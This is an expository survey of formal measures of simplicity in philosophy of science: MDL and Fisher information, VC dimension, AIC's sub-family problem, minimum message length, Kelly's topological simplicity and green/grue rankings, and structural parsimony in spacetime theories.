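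For a coin, the derivative is 1/θ if the coin lands heads and −1/(1 − θ) if it lands tails. The expected square is θ × 1/θ² + (1 − θ) × 1/(1 − θ)², which simplifies to 1/[θ(1 − θ)]. The integral of its square root from 0 to 1 is π. With 100 tosses, the penalty is ½ ln(100/2π) + ln π = 1.38 + 1.14, or about 2.5 nats. The exact sum gives about 2.6.

We can now check whether the integral depends on the choice of parameter. Let φ be another label for the members of the family, such as θ². By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to φ is the derivative with respect to θ multiplied by dθ/dφ. The Fisher information contains the square of this derivative, so

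√*I*(φ) dφ = √*I*(θ) |dθ/dφ| dφ = √*I*(θ) dθ.

The factor that changes the Fisher information exactly compensates for the change in the width of the interval. With several parameters, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives plays the same role. So the integral for coins is π whether they are labelled by θ or by θ². The coins with θ below 1/2 are the same as those with θ² below 1/4, and they contribute π/2 under either label.

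Balasubramanian (1996), in *A Geometric Formulation of Occam's Razor For Inference of Parametric Distributions*, interprets the integral geometrically by treating a family as a curved surface in the space of all probability distributions. The Fisher information is the natural measure of distance on this surface, so the integral is the surface's volume. Roughly, the penalty is the logarithm of the number of members that one could tell apart with *n* observations. For 100 coin tosses, that number is about 12.5. Balasubramanian also derives corrections to the usual description length that can matter when data are few.

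### Families with the same number of parameters

AIC and BIC give the same penalty to every family with the same *k*, while the MDL penalty also depends on how much the members differ. For example, the family of coins whose chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6 has one parameter, as does the family of all coins, but the integral in its MDL penalty is only 0.40, compared with π for all coins. For large samples, its penalty is therefore about 2.1 nats lower.

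Myung, Pitt and colleagues, in *The Use of MDL to Select among Computational Models of Cognition*, brought the measure into psychology, where rival models often have the same number of parameters. For example, Fechner's law, *y* = *a* ln(*x* + *b*), and Stevens's law, *y* = *axᵇ*, both use two parameters to relate a sound's intensity *x* to its perceived loudness *y*. When *a* is positive, Fechner's curve always flattens out as the sound gets more intense, while Stevens's can flatten out, stay straight or get steeper, depending on *b*. In work on the geometry of such models, Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt found that Stevens's law has the larger penalty. AIC would penalize both laws equally because they have the same number of parameters, so it would choose whichever fits better, which favors the more flexible one.

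The sine family from the previous section, *y* = sin(*ax*), is an extreme case. We can compare it with the lines through the origin, *y* = *bx*, which also have one parameter. Suppose we take many readings, spread evenly between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, with normal errors of size σ. For lines with slopes between −1 and 1, the integral is about 1.15/σ. For sine curves with *a* between 0 and 100, it is about 41/σ. The sine family's penalty is therefore about 3.6 nats larger, whatever the size of the errors. If *a* can go up to 10,000, the difference grows by another 4.6 nats.

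The integral is infinite if *a* has no upper limit, and so is the integral for the straight lines if their slopes have no limit. To compare such families, we have to restrict the parameters, and the restriction affects the penalty. Allowing slopes between −10 and 10 instead of −1 and 1 adds 2.3 nats. Using Fisher information keeps the measure the same when the curves are relabelled, but it doesn't determine which curves to include.

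The VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family can sort into two classes in every possible way, gives a sharper result for the sine family. Each value of *a* gives a rule that puts a point *x* in the upper class if sin(*ax*) is positive and in the lower class if it is negative.

Take the points 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and suppose we want the first and third in the lower class and the second in the upper class. We write 1 for "lower" and 0 for "upper", use these as the tens, hundreds and thousands digits of a number, and put a 1 in the units place. This gives 1011, so we let *a* = 1011π. The values of *ax* are then:

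| Point | *ax* | Sign of sin(*ax*) | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 101.1π | Negative | Lower |
| 0.01 | 10.11π | Positive | Upper |
| 0.001 | 1.011π | Negative | Lower |

The method works for any division, and we can add the points 0.0001, 0.00001 and so on, using one more digit of *a* for each. So for any number of points, there is a set that the family can sort in every possible way, which means the family's VC dimension is infinite. The single parameter *a* stores all the answers in its digits, much as Scorzato's Ξ stores the values of many equations. We can detect this from the VC dimension but not from the number of parameters. We don't need to examine the digits or the formula, because the VC dimension depends only on which divisions the family can produce.

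The VC dimension applies directly to classification problems, and related measures cover some other kinds of prediction. In *Follow-up on Cherkassky's Comments*, Grünwald calls the theory behind it one of the most important achievements in its field, but doesn't see how it plays a direct role in some prediction problems, such as predicting a sequence step by step when each prediction is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome.

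None of these measures distinguishes the green hypothesis from the grue one. As single hypotheses, both have a *k* of 0, an MDL penalty of 0 and a VC dimension of 0. To get different values, we have to place each hypothesis in a larger family, and we can choose that family in more than one way. The family "emeralds change colour at some date" contains the grue hypothesis, and "emeralds change gruler at some date" contains the green one.

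### The sub-family problem

The choice of family is also a problem for ordinary curves. Forster and Sober identified this as the *sub-family problem* in the 1994 paper in which they recommended AIC to philosophers. Suppose we fit all cubic curves to some data and the best one is *y* = 5*x*³ + 6*x*² + 2*x* + 7. The family of cubics has four parameters, so AIC subtracts 4 from the log-likelihood of this curve. But we can also define a new family with this curve as its only member. This family has no adjustable parameters, so AIC subtracts nothing, and it scores 4 points higher than the cubics with the same fit. If we can do this with any curve, the penalty for complexity never applies, and the curve that fits best always scores highest. The same problem arises for BIC and the MDL penalty.

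Forster and Sober replied that the new family's score is misleading, even though it is right on average. They compared it to weighing something on a kitchen scale and then tossing a coin, adding 10 kg for heads and subtracting 10 kg for tails. The result is correct on average, but if the scale shows 7 kg and the coin lands heads, we know that 17 kg is too high. Forster and Sober called such an estimate *epistemically biased*. They supported the comparison with a theorem that splits the error of an AIC score into three parts, and argued that one part tends to be large and positive for a small family that lies very close to the data.

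Larski agrees that the score is biased but denies that this follows from the theorem, and quotes I. A. Kieseppä's complaint that the argument is clever but not rigorous enough to evaluate. Fatollahi and Alishahi accept much of the argument but think it counts against good hypotheses too. A physicist might have a theoretical reason to expect exactly *y* = 5*x*³ + 6*x*² + 2*x* + 7, and the data might then match it. The physicist's family also has one member and lies very close to the data, yet the match is a spectacular success for the hypothesis and not a reason for suspicion.

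Fatollahi and Alishahi tested the difference by simulating ten million sets of 100 readings from a known curve. When they constructed a new one-member family from the best cubic each time, its score was too high by an average of 4.00 points, which was its whole advantage over the cubics. They then fixed a single curve in advance, close to the true one, and looked only at the data sets where it lay near the best cubic. Its average advantage over the cubics was 3.22 points and the average error was only 0.43, so most of the advantage was genuine.

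They explain this by asking what would have happened if the data had been different. The physicist would have tested the same curve on the new data, and for a fixed curve AIC is right on average. A person who always picks the best cubic would have picked a different one, and the score for that procedure is too high by 4 on average. Fatollahi and Alishahi conclude that AIC and BIC are reliable only if we have a positive reason, independent of the current data, for considering each family.

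Larski suggests two other ways to remove the problem. We can choose the candidates as if we hadn't seen the data, or we can count every parameter that somebody could have adjusted. Under the second rule, the best cubic still has four parameters even if we declare it a family of its own.

These solutions work as advice for statisticians, but they create a problem for anyone looking for a semantic measure. The physicist and the person who picks the best cubic end up with the same hypothesis, data and fit, yet the score is trustworthy in one case and 4 points too high in the other because they arrived at the hypothesis differently. Someone who found the equation on a piece of paper couldn't tell which correction to make. So although *k* is a property of the content of a family, it doesn't measure the content of a single hypothesis.

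### Variables and candidates

André Kukla raised a related problem in 1995. The family *y* = *a* + *bx* + 5*x*² has two adjustable parameters, like the family of straight lines. If both families fit the data equally well, AIC gives them the same score, and we can build infinitely many similar families with as many bumps as we like. According to Larski, Forster answered with a geometrical argument that a family of this kind, chosen at random, will on average predict less accurately than the straight lines. Kieseppä objected that the argument doesn't apply if someone happened to include the family before seeing the data.

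Kukla's family no longer looks artificial if we record *v* = *y* − 5*x*² instead of *y*, because it becomes *v* = *a* + *bx*, the family of straight lines in *x* and *v*. The same is true of the growing crystal from the previous section, where one scientist fitted a straight line to lengths and the other to areas. Both families have two parameters.

The scientists will agree about any family they both consider. Converting the readings from length to area changes every family's log-likelihood by the same amount, if we also convert the distribution of errors. AIC therefore ranks the converted families in the same order, which satisfies part of the translation condition. But the rule "start with straight lines and add terms only if the data justify them" fails the condition, because it gives the scientists different lists of candidates. Larski cites Kieseppä's conclusion that we have to fix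 a representation before we can use the visual simplicity of curves to assign prior probabilities.

Fatollahi and Alishahi show why putting every family on the list to avoid the choice makes things worse. If we add every cubic as a family of its own, the winner is always the best-fitting cubic, and the sub-family problem returns even though nobody tailored a family to the data. Less extreme lists have the same defect. Suppose that several families are equally accurate and that each score is independently 1 point too high or 1 point too low, with equal probability. With one family, the average error is 0. With two, the winning score is 1 point too high in three cases out of four, so its average error is 0.5. With ten, it is 0.998.

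A short list can also go wrong, since every family on it may misdescribe the data. Spanos (2010) argues that AIC, BIC, MDL and similar procedures lead to unreliable inferences because they do not check the chosen families against the data. For example, if each error in a series of readings resembles the one before, a comparison of lines and parabolas that assumes independent errors may favor the parabola because it follows a run of similar errors. The reliability of the probabilities in these measures therefore depends on the assumptions about noise, which are easy to overlook because all the curves share them.

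### Minimum message length

Dowe, Gardner and Oppy, in *Bayes not Bust! Why Simplicity is no Problem for Bayesians*, defend a rival to AIC that they believe handles these problems better, the *minimum message length* (MML) method developed by Chris Wallace and colleagues. MML compares hypotheses by the length of a two-part message that conveys the data. The first part states a hypothesis, and the second gives the data in a code that would be efficient if the hypothesis were true. The best hypothesis is the one that makes the whole message shortest. A detailed hypothesis lengthens the first part, so it is worth stating only if it shortens the second part by more.

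The sender and receiver agree on a codebook before they see any data. It gives shorter codes to hypotheses with higher prior probabilities, so the method is Bayesian. Dowe and colleagues describe a codebook for 100 coin tosses that contains only ten estimates of θ when all values of θ are equally probable in advance. A sender who observes between 33 and 49 heads, for example, reports 0.41. More precise estimates would lengthen the first part of the message by more than they would shorten the second.

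This agrees quite well with MDL, which implied that 100 tosses could distinguish about 12.5 coins. We can also compare the penalties. Every number of heads from 0 to 100 has a prior probability of 1/101, so the range from 33 to 49 has a probability of 17/101, and it takes 1.8 nats to state the estimate 0.41. If there are 49 heads, the second part of the message is also 1.3 nats longer than with the best-fitting estimate of 0.49, so the total penalty is 3.1 nats. For 41 heads it is 1.8 nats. The MDL penalty of 2.5 nats lies between the two.

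Message length handles the sub-family problem better than AIC does. Declaring the best cubic to be a family of its own doesn't remove its coefficients from the message, because the receiver still needs them to decode the data. The sender could save space with a codebook that has a very short code for this cubic, but the codebook must be fixed before the data arrive, and a short code implies a high prior probability. Dowe and colleagues use the same approach to explain why it can be reasonable to choose a straight line over a parabola, although the family of parabolas contains the lines and so can't be less probable. They choose the hypothesis that gives the shortest message, and naming the larger family makes the message longer unless a better fit shortens the encoded data by more than the extra coefficient adds.

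Dowe and colleagues also report that MML beats AIC in every direct comparison they know of. One study compared twelve methods for choosing among 36 variables that might predict the intensity of tropical cyclones. On artificial data, MML reliably found the true model, while AIC included too many variables. In another of their examples, the task is to decide whether some points come from the whole interval between 0 and 1 or from an interval with a gap in it. With 100 points and no real gap, the largest space between neighbouring points is about 0.046 on average. A model with a gap of that size improves the log-likelihood by 4.7, more than the AIC penalty of 2 for the gap's two endpoints. AIC therefore detects a gap where there is none, while MML requires a space about twice as large before it detects one.

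The example is a good reason not to use AIC everywhere, but it is a harsh criticism of Akaike. His derivation assumes that the probabilities change smoothly with the parameters, which they don't when a parameter is the edge of a gap. Dowe and colleagues are also comparing methods with different purposes, since AIC is designed for accurate prediction and MML for finding the true model.

The prior matters most for the problem of language. Dowe and colleagues show that a change of parameter makes no difference to MML as long as we translate the prior as well, so MML satisfies the equivalence condition. But someone has to choose the prior first, and two people who both treat all values of "the parameter" as equally probable can end up with different codebooks. If all values of θ are equally probable, 100 tails in a row have a prior probability of 1/101, and stating the estimate θ = 0 takes 4.6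 nats. If all values of θ² are equally probable instead, the prior probability falls to 1/5151, and stating the estimate takes 8.5 nats if it keeps a code of its own.

Dowe and colleagues accept that choosing a code amounts to choosing a prior. They think the sender and receiver should use a language that both regard as efficient, with shorter codes for more plausible theories. That is sensible advice for two people who share a background, but green and grue would then differ in message length only because the sender and receiver already found green emeralds more plausible.

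### More parameters than data

Some models with far more parameters than data predict very well, although all of these penalties suggest that they should predict badly. In a 2025 review in PNAS, Dubova and colleagues reconsidered the preference for parsimony in light of these successes, which include predicting how proteins fold. They concluded that science sometimes needs more complex models, and that simple and complex models can complement each other.

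This is partly because *k* no longer measures what it measured in Akaike's theorem. If there are more parameters than data points, infinitely many parameter settings usually fit the data perfectly, and no single member fits best. The prediction then depends on how the fitting procedure chooses among the perfect fits. The MDL formula also fails if different settings produce the same distribution, because the determinant of the Fisher information is then zero.

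A common procedure chooses the perfect fit with the smallest coefficients, measured by the sum of their squares. This is another kind of simplicity, and it can keep a very large model from following the noise too wildly. But the size of a coefficient depends on the units. Suppose we predict a quantity *y* from an object's mass and length with the formula *y* = *b*₁ × mass + *b*₂ × length. Our only observation is an object of 1 kg and 1 m, with *y* = 2. The smallest coefficients that fit are *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 1, so the formula predicts 3 for an object of 2 kg and 1 m. If we record the length in decimetres instead, the first object has a length of 10, and the smallest coefficients are about 0.02 and 0.2. The formula then predicts about 2.02 for the second object.

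## Simplicity as a feature of the question under inquiry

*A Topological Theory of Empirical Simplicity* (Kelly, Genin and Lin, 2014) treats simplicity as a relation between rival answers to a question, whereas most measures assign a value to a hypothesis or a family of hypotheses. Which answer is simpler depends on what evidence scientists could receive and which answers that evidence could rule out. The length of a formula does not matter. Kelly had already rejected program length as a measure of simplicity in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (2005) because it is a matter of arbitrary convention.

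### Worlds, information and frontiers

On this account, an inquiry consists of a set of possible worlds, the information that scientists could receive in each world, and a question. The question divides the worlds into answers, so that exactly one is true in each world.

Suppose someone examines one emerald every year, forever, and each emerald is either green or blue. A world is an endless series of colours, and a piece of information is a record of the series up to some year. The question is whether all the emeralds are green. Information *refutes* an answer if it is incompatible with every world in which that answer is true. A single blue emerald refutes "all are green", but no record of green emeralds, however long, refutes "some are blue", because a blue one may still turn up.

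The *closure* of an answer is the set of worlds in which no information will ever refute it. This includes every world in which the answer is true, and it may include others. These others make up the answer's *frontier*, where the answer is false but nobody will ever refute it. The world in which all emeralds are green is on the frontier of "some are blue". The frontier of "all are green" is empty, because in every other world a blue emerald eventually appears. (The terms come from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies closeness without measuring distances. The all-green world is a *limit* of worlds with blue emeralds, because some of them match it for as long as one likes.)

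We call answer A simpler than answer B if every world in which A is true lies on the frontier of B, meaning that B is false in that world but evidence will never rule it out. So "all are green" is simpler than "some are blue", but not the other way round.

The ordering also ranks straight lines above parabolas with a non-zero *x*² term. If every measurement has a margin of error, any readings that fit a straight line also fit a very slightly curved parabola. If the true curve is a parabola, precise enough readings will eventually refute every straight line. This argument doesn't need a prior probability that the coefficient of *x*² is zero, but it does need the margin of error. Three exact readings on a straight line would refute every such parabola, and three that were not on a line would refute every line, so neither answer would be simpler. Lines therefore lose their advantage when the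 instruments become perfect, which seems odd but follows from making simplicity depend on the available information.

### The published versions

Genin and Kelly's *Theory Choice, Theory Change, and Inductive Truth-Conduciveness* (2015) gives the definition with the frontier. The 2014 version by Kelly and colleagues requires only that the A-worlds lie in the closure of B, which means that all information compatible with A is also compatible with B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002, revised 2026) also uses this version. The two versions agree about rival answers to a single question, because rival answers share no worlds.

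The closure and frontier versions give different results for hypotheses that overlap. "The relation is quadratic and Jeffreys's middle name was Geoffrey" lies entirely within the closure of "the relation is quadratic", so the closure version makes the longer claim at least as simple, as Popper's falsifiability did. The longer claim doesn't lie on the frontier of the shorter one, because both can be true. Kelly and Genin revise the ordering in response to this objection in *A Topological Explication of Empirical Simplicity*. They also weaken it by requiring only that *some* A-world lie on the frontier of B.

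The ordering can also be circular. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one hypothesis is that all but finitely many swans are white, and its rival is that all but finitely many are black. No finite number of swans refutes either, so each is simpler than the other. Kelly and colleagues avoid such circles by replacing the question with a finer one, whose true answer always becomes refutable at some point. "Exactly two swans are black" is such an answer, because once two black swans have appeared, a third would refute it.

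### Changing one's mind on the way to the truth

Preferring answers that are simpler in this sense avoids unnecessary changes of mind. Suppose a scientist who has seen only green emeralds answers that some are blue. If green emeralds keep appearing, the scientist must eventually switch to "all are green", or they would never reach the truth if all emeralds are in fact green. But a blue emerald may still appear after the switch, and then the scientist has to go back to "some are blue". Someone who starts with "all are green" changes their mind at most once and never returns to an answer they have given up.

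Genin and Kelly prove a general result of this kind about methods that are guaranteed to settle on the true answer eventually, whichever world we are in. If such a method never returns to an abandoned answer, it never chooses an answer while a simpler one is compatible with the evidence. The proof follows the same steps as the example. A method that chooses the more complex answer B must switch to the simpler answer A if A is true. Since A's worlds are on B's frontier, the evidence that prompted the switch can't have refuted B. Later evidence may therefore support B, and the method would then have to return to it.

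Sometimes there is no single simplest answer. For example, two causal diagrams may explain the same correlations with the same number of arrows. *Realism, Rhetoric, and Reliability* (Kelly, Genin and Lin, 2016) proves that a method that minimizes reversals of opinion has to wait in such cases until further evidence breaks the tie.

An earlier theorem covers errors as well as changes of mind. In *A New Solution to the Puzzle of Simplicity*, Kelly (2007) considers a scientist looking for the terms of an unknown polynomial. Each term produces an effect that the scientist will eventually detect, though it may take arbitrarily long. A scientist who includes only the terms detected so far changes their mind at most once per term, or three times if the law has three terms. A scientist who starts with an undetected term can be wrong four times when the law has three terms, because all the effects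 may stay hidden until the scientist drops that term and then appear one by one. Kelly proves that choosing the simplest theory, and keeping it as long as it remains the simplest, is necessary and sufficient for the best worst-case performance at each level of complexity.

These guarantees concern the worst case. If a blue emerald appears soon, a scientist who predicted one from the start does better. Kelly also shows that simplicity need not reduce the average number of changes. Suppose the probability is 0.4 that all emeralds are green, 0.55 that the first blue one appears before 2050, and 0.05 that it appears later. A scientist who starts with "all are green" changes their mind with probability 0.6. Another starts with "some are blue" and switches in 2050 if none has appeared. This second scientist changes once if all emeralds are green and twice if the first blue one appears late, for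 an average of 0.4 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.5. The first scientist is sure to beat every such rival on average only if "all are green" has a probability of at least one half, and assuming this would beg the question.

The theorems also assume that evidence can refute an answer outright, but a million tails in a row are logically compatible with a coin that nearly always lands heads. For such cases Kelly and Genin replace refutation with statistical tests with a limited chance of error. "The coin is fair" is then simpler than "the coin is biased", because no number of tosses can rule out every bias very close to 1/2. The result is the same whether we label the coins by θ or by θ², since relabelling them doesn't change which coins are limits of which. Methods that avoid large cycles in their chances of giving each answer must again follow a version of Ockham's razor.

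### Green and grue as limits

"Some are blue" covers every way blue emeralds could appear, but the grue hypothesis specifies a date. An example in Oliver Schulte's *Means-Ends Epistemology* (1999) handles individual dates by treating each possible world as a separate answer. In one world emeralds are always green, and for each year *n* there is another in which they are green until *n* and blue from then on. H1 is true in the first world, and H2 is true in the world where *n* is 2050.

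Only "always green" is a limit of the other worlds. However many green emeralds have appeared, they also fit the worlds in which the change to blue comes later. But if the first blue emerald appears in 2050, it rules out "always green" and every other date for the change.

The ordering by frontiers still doesn't make H1 simpler than H2. The emerald examined in 2050 will refute one of them, so neither is on the other's frontier. "Always green" is on the frontier of "emeralds turn blue in some year", but not on the frontier of any particular grue hypothesis.

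A related measure, the *simplicity rank*, separates H1 from H2. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's description, a hypothesis has rank 0 if some finite evidence could single it out from all its rivals. Once these hypotheses are removed, those that finite evidence could single out from the rest have rank 1, and so on. A higher rank means a simpler hypothesis. Every grue hypothesis has rank 0, because its first blue emerald singles it out. Only "always green" then remains, so it has rank 1.

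The highest rank is also the number of changes of mind that the best method may need. Someone who conjectures "always green" needs at most one change. Someone who conjectures H2 may have to give it up in 2050, settle on "always green" some years later, and then give that up when a blue emerald appears in 2063. This person changes their mind twice but never returns to an earlier answer, so the theorem about cycles doesn't rule out conjecturing H2. The case for green depends on the stronger aim of minimising all changes of mind.

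To check the translation condition, we can describe the same worlds in grulers:

| In colours | In grulers |
|---|---|
| Always green | Grue until 2050, then bleen |
| Green until 2040, then blue | Grue until 2040, bleen until 2050, then grue |
| Green until 2050, then blue | Always grue |
| Green until 2060, then blue | Grue until 2050, bleen until 2060, then grue |

"Always grue" looks like the most uniform history in the right-hand column, but it is still not a limit of the others. Once emeralds have been grue every year through 2050, every other history on the list is ruled out. "Grue until 2050, then bleen" is still a limit, because the change back to grue can come arbitrarily late. A record of colours and years contains the same information as a record of grulers and years, so people with either vocabulary will assign the same ranks.

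In particle physics, the ranks favour the theory with more independent conservation laws, because each law rules out reactions that experiments might otherwise reveal. The ranks therefore don't always favour the theory that posits less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schulte's method of ruling out as many unobserved reactions as possible gives laws that make the same predictions as the Standard Model's conservation laws, which include conservation of charge and baryon number.

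### Adding worlds to the list

The preference for green depends on which worlds are on the list. Suppose we add worlds in which emeralds turn blue in 2050 but return to green in some later year. "Always grue" is now a limit too, because any record of grue emeralds also matches a world in which the return to green comes later. The ranks change as follows:

| Possible histories of emeralds | Rank of "always green" | Rank of "always grue" | Best conjecture before 2050 |
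|---|---|---|---|
| Always green, or blue from any one year on | 1 | 0 | Always green |
| The same, plus blue in 2050 and green again from any later year | 1 | 1 | None yet |
| Always green, always grue, or blue in 2050 and green again from any later year | 0 | 1 | Always grue |
| Always green, blue from any year on, or blue from any year and green again from any later year | 2 | 1 | Always green |

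With the second list, green and grue tie, and the best method is to suspend judgement until 2050. A scientist who conjectures "always green" today may have to switch to grue in 2050 and then switch again when emeralds return to green. Waiting until 2050 reduces the maximum number of switches to one. But real scientists don't wait, so with this list the method doesn't reproduce their preference for green.

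In 2000, David Chart used worlds of this kind to construct a problem in which Schulte's method selects "all emeralds are grue" after a sample of green emeralds. The third list produces this result. Chart concluded that the method doesn't solve Goodman's problem, and that we should ask about the set of alternatives in which a hypothesis appears.

In *What To Believe and What To Take Seriously*, Schulte accepts that Chart's construction is correct and takes it as proof that the method has no bias towards green and blue. In his view, evidence supports a hypothesis only relative to a list of alternatives. The method is for choosing a hypothesis from a list, and deciding which hypotheses belong on the list is a separate problem. Schulte used the grue hypotheses because Goodman had discussed them, not because they were simpler or more worthy of testing. He points out that solving the problem of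 the list wouldn't make the method redundant, because several serious candidates will almost always remain.

Schulte's distinction is fair, but it moves the difficulty that grue raises to the choice of list. The second and third lists are arguably lopsided, since they let emeralds return to green only if they turned blue in 2050. The fourth list favours green and treats all dates alike, but it does so in terms of colour. Someone who thinks in grulers would find it more natural to list "always grue" and "grue until any one year, then bleen". On that list, "always grue" has rank 1 and "always green" has rank 0. So the ranks pass the translation condition once we have a list, but the rule "list the histories with at most one change" fails it.

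We could make the list of histories neutral between the two vocabularies by including every history that starts green and changes colour a finite number of times, since such a history also changes gruler a finite number of times. But then no finite evidence singles out any history, and the procedure can't assign even the first rank. Kelly similarly grants that his argument doesn't support Ockham's razor when the task is to identify an arbitrary computable function.

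We can get a ranking back by asking a coarser question about the same histories. If the question is how often emeralds change colour, "never" is simpler than "once", and "once" is simpler than "twice", because another change can always come later. This favours green over grue, but the same reasoning favours grue if the question is how often emeralds change gruler. People with different vocabularies will agree on the ranking for each question but may disagree about which question to ask.

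### Confidence in simple theories

Some theories differ in ways that no evidence could reveal. In *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency*, Fitzpatrick (2013) points out that Kelly's argument can't help us choose between such theories, because no method could be guaranteed to find the true one. For example, if no experiment could ever show how many neutrinos share the missing energy in beta decay, a theory with one neutrino would be no simpler, on Kelly's account, than a theory with seventeen million.

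Fitzpatrick's main objection to Kelly's argument applies even when evidence will eventually decide between the theories. Standard aerodynamics has a grue-like rival that fits all past flights but predicts that aircraft will start falling out of the sky tomorrow. Passengers who board a plane tomorrow will be confident that the rival is false. Kelly's argument supports preferring the standard theory only because that preference limits how often scientists might have to change their minds before reaching the truth. The argument gives no reason to expect the standard theory to predict tomorrow's flights better than its rival does. Fitzpatrick compares the problem to Wesley Salmon's complaint that Popper's method gives no reason to rely on the predictions of well-tested theories.

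Kelly accepts that simplicity doesn't indicate which theory is true. He could argue that nobody has justified confident predictions in a way that would satisfy a sceptic about induction, so we should settle for an efficient route to the truth. Fitzpatrick agrees that nobody has, but thinks prediction is too central to science for an account of scientific methods to leave it out. If simplicity underlies our preference for even the best-tested theories, whatever justifies that preference must also justify some confidence in their predictions.

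One could also reply that scientists should give simpler theories higher degrees of belief because doing so helps them converge efficiently. The passengers would then have a number for their confidence, but as Fitzpatrick argues, the reason for choosing that number would still concern the long run and not tomorrow's flight. Efficiency therefore can't explain why scientists treat simpler theories as more plausible, the practice that puzzled Sober. The objection doesn't affect the definition of simplicity, which could be correct even if simplicity were no guide to truth.

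## Comparing how much structure theories ascribe to the world

Philosophers of physics often compare theories by how much *structure* they ascribe to the world, as distinct from how many things they posit. The standard example is absolute rest. Newton thought there was a fact about whether a ship is really at rest, not just whether it is moving relative to the shore. But his laws of motion don't need this fact, because they relate forces to accelerations, and adding the same constant velocity to everything leaves all accelerations unchanged. The laws therefore also work in *Galilean* spacetime, which is *Newtonian* spacetime without absolute rest.

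Many philosophers think this makes the Galilean theory better. Barrett (2022), in *How to Count Structure*, calls the general principle *structural parsimony*: other things being equal, we should prefer theories that posit less structure. Some defenders, such as Jill North, think removing surplus structure shows us what the world is really like. Barrett adds the practical reason that we are then less likely to mistake an arbitrary choice of scale or coordinates for a feature of the world.

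A theory can also have too little structure. Weatherall and Feintzeig (2026), in *The Geometry of the "Gauge Argument"*, describe an argument for Galilean spacetime, which they name after Hermann Weyl and Howard Stein. Newtonian spacetime has more structure than Newton's physics needs, while *Leibnizian* spacetime, which has less structure than Galilean spacetime, has too little to support it. Leibnizian spacetime has durations and distances, but it doesn't distinguish straight paths through time from curved ones, so it doesn't define the accelerations that Newton's laws relate to forces.

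### Symmetry as a guide to structure

The most common way to compare amounts of structure uses *automorphisms*, which are rearrangements of a structure's elements that leave the structure unchanged. Three points with no structure have six automorphisms, because we can rearrange them in any way. If one point is marked, only two rearrangements keep the mark in place: moving nothing, and swapping the other two points. If the points are ordered, only moving nothing preserves the order. Adding structure has reduced the number of automorphisms from six to two to one.

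This suggests the criterion that X has more structure than Y if and only if X's automorphisms are a proper subset of Y's.

To apply this to spacetime, suppose space has one dimension, so that each event has a time *t* and a position *x*. Both spacetimes have facts about the time between events, the distance between simultaneous events, and which paths are straight. Newtonian spacetime also has a fact about which paths are at rest. Now suppose every event moves from (*t*, *x*) to (*t*, *x* + 5*t*). A body at rest at position 0 passes through (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), which move to (0, 0), (1, 5) and (2, 10). The path is still straight, and all times are unchanged. Simultaneous events move by the same amount, so the distances between them don't change either.

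This rearrangement is therefore an automorphism of Galilean spacetime, but not of Newtonian spacetime, because the body is no longer at rest. But every automorphism of Newtonian spacetime preserves everything in Galilean spacetime. So Newtonian spacetime has more structure.

Barrett supports the criterion by connecting it to definability. A structure *implicitly defines* a relation if all the structure's automorphisms preserve that relation. If X and Y have the same elements, then X has more structure than Y by the criterion exactly when X implicitly defines all of Y's relations but Y doesn't implicitly define all of X's. Galilean spacetime doesn't implicitly define absolute rest, so absolute rest can't be defined in terms of durations, distances and straight paths.

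The criterion also partly protects against tricks with notation. Suppose a theory has a word for "admires" and another for "admires itself". Deleting the second word doesn't change the automorphisms, because we can still define it using the first. Similarly, the trivialisation argument doesn't affect the criterion if the new symbol and the old ones can define each other.

John Earman hoped to remove spacetime points from general relativity by rewriting the theory in terms of algebras of fields. Later work, which Barrett describes, showed that the points can be defined from the fields, so the rewriting hadn't removed them. We therefore can't tell how much structure a theory posits just from the structures its formulation mentions.

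### Pairs that the criterion can't rank

Many pairs of structures are incomparable because neither set of automorphisms contains the other. In *Definable coordinate geometries over fields, part 2* (2025), Madarász, Stannett and Székely apply a theorem that, within a broad class of geometries, one geometry can explicitly define all of another's concepts exactly when every automorphism of the first is also an automorphism of the second. The theorem confirms that Newtonian spacetime has more structure than Galilean spacetime. But Galilean spacetime and the spacetime of special relativity are incomparable, so structural parsimony gives no reason to prefer either. Only Galilean spacetime has absolute simultaneity, and only the spacetime of special relativity has a fact about which events a ray of light could connect.

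The comparison between Newtonian and relativistic spacetime depends on whether the units of measurement belong to the structure. Barrett earlier fixed the units and found that Newtonian spacetime has more structure. Madarász and colleagues leave the units open and find the two spacetimes incomparable. Without fixed units, doubling all times and tripling all distances is an automorphism of Newtonian spacetime, but not of relativistic spacetime, because it changes which events light can connect. If light travels one unit of distance per unit of time, it can connect events that are one unit apart in both time and space. After the transformation, those events are two units apart in time and three in space, so light can no longer connect them.

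A different problem affects structures whose only automorphism is moving nothing. No structure can have fewer automorphisms than that, so the criterion can't recognise any further additions. If we paint the first of the three ordered points red, we add something that the order alone doesn't tell us, namely which places are red. But there is still one automorphism, so the criterion finds no extra structure. (One could reply that the order already lets us single out the first point. With infinitely many points, however, there are additions that no formula in the old vocabulary can define, and the criterion misses those too.)

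In *On automorphism criteria for comparing amounts of mathematical structure*, Barrett, Manchak and Weatherall (2023) take an L-shaped region of a flat relativistic spacetime as an example. Its irregular outline leaves it with no automorphism except the identity. Adding an orientation to the region should count as adding structure, but the automorphism criterion doesn't detect the difference.

Barrett and colleagues also consider an alternative by Isaac Wilhelm, which compares the abstract pattern of the automorphisms and ignores which elements they move. It can therefore compare structures with different elements, but it has the odd result that an infinite set with one marked element has no more structure than the same set without the mark. They conclude that no criterion based on automorphisms alone can be fully satisfactory. Another approach uses a space's privileged coordinates, on the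 idea that a space with more of them has less structure. In *What Do Privileged Coordinates Tell Us about Structure?*, Barrett and Manchak show that a natural version of this approach shares one of the well-known problems with automorphisms.

### Two formulations of classical mechanics

Lagrangian mechanics describes a classical system by its positions and velocities, and Hamiltonian mechanics by its positions and momenta. Physicists usually treat these as two ways of writing the same theory. In 2009 North argued, controversially, that the Hamiltonian version posits less structure, and that the two theories therefore can't be equivalent.

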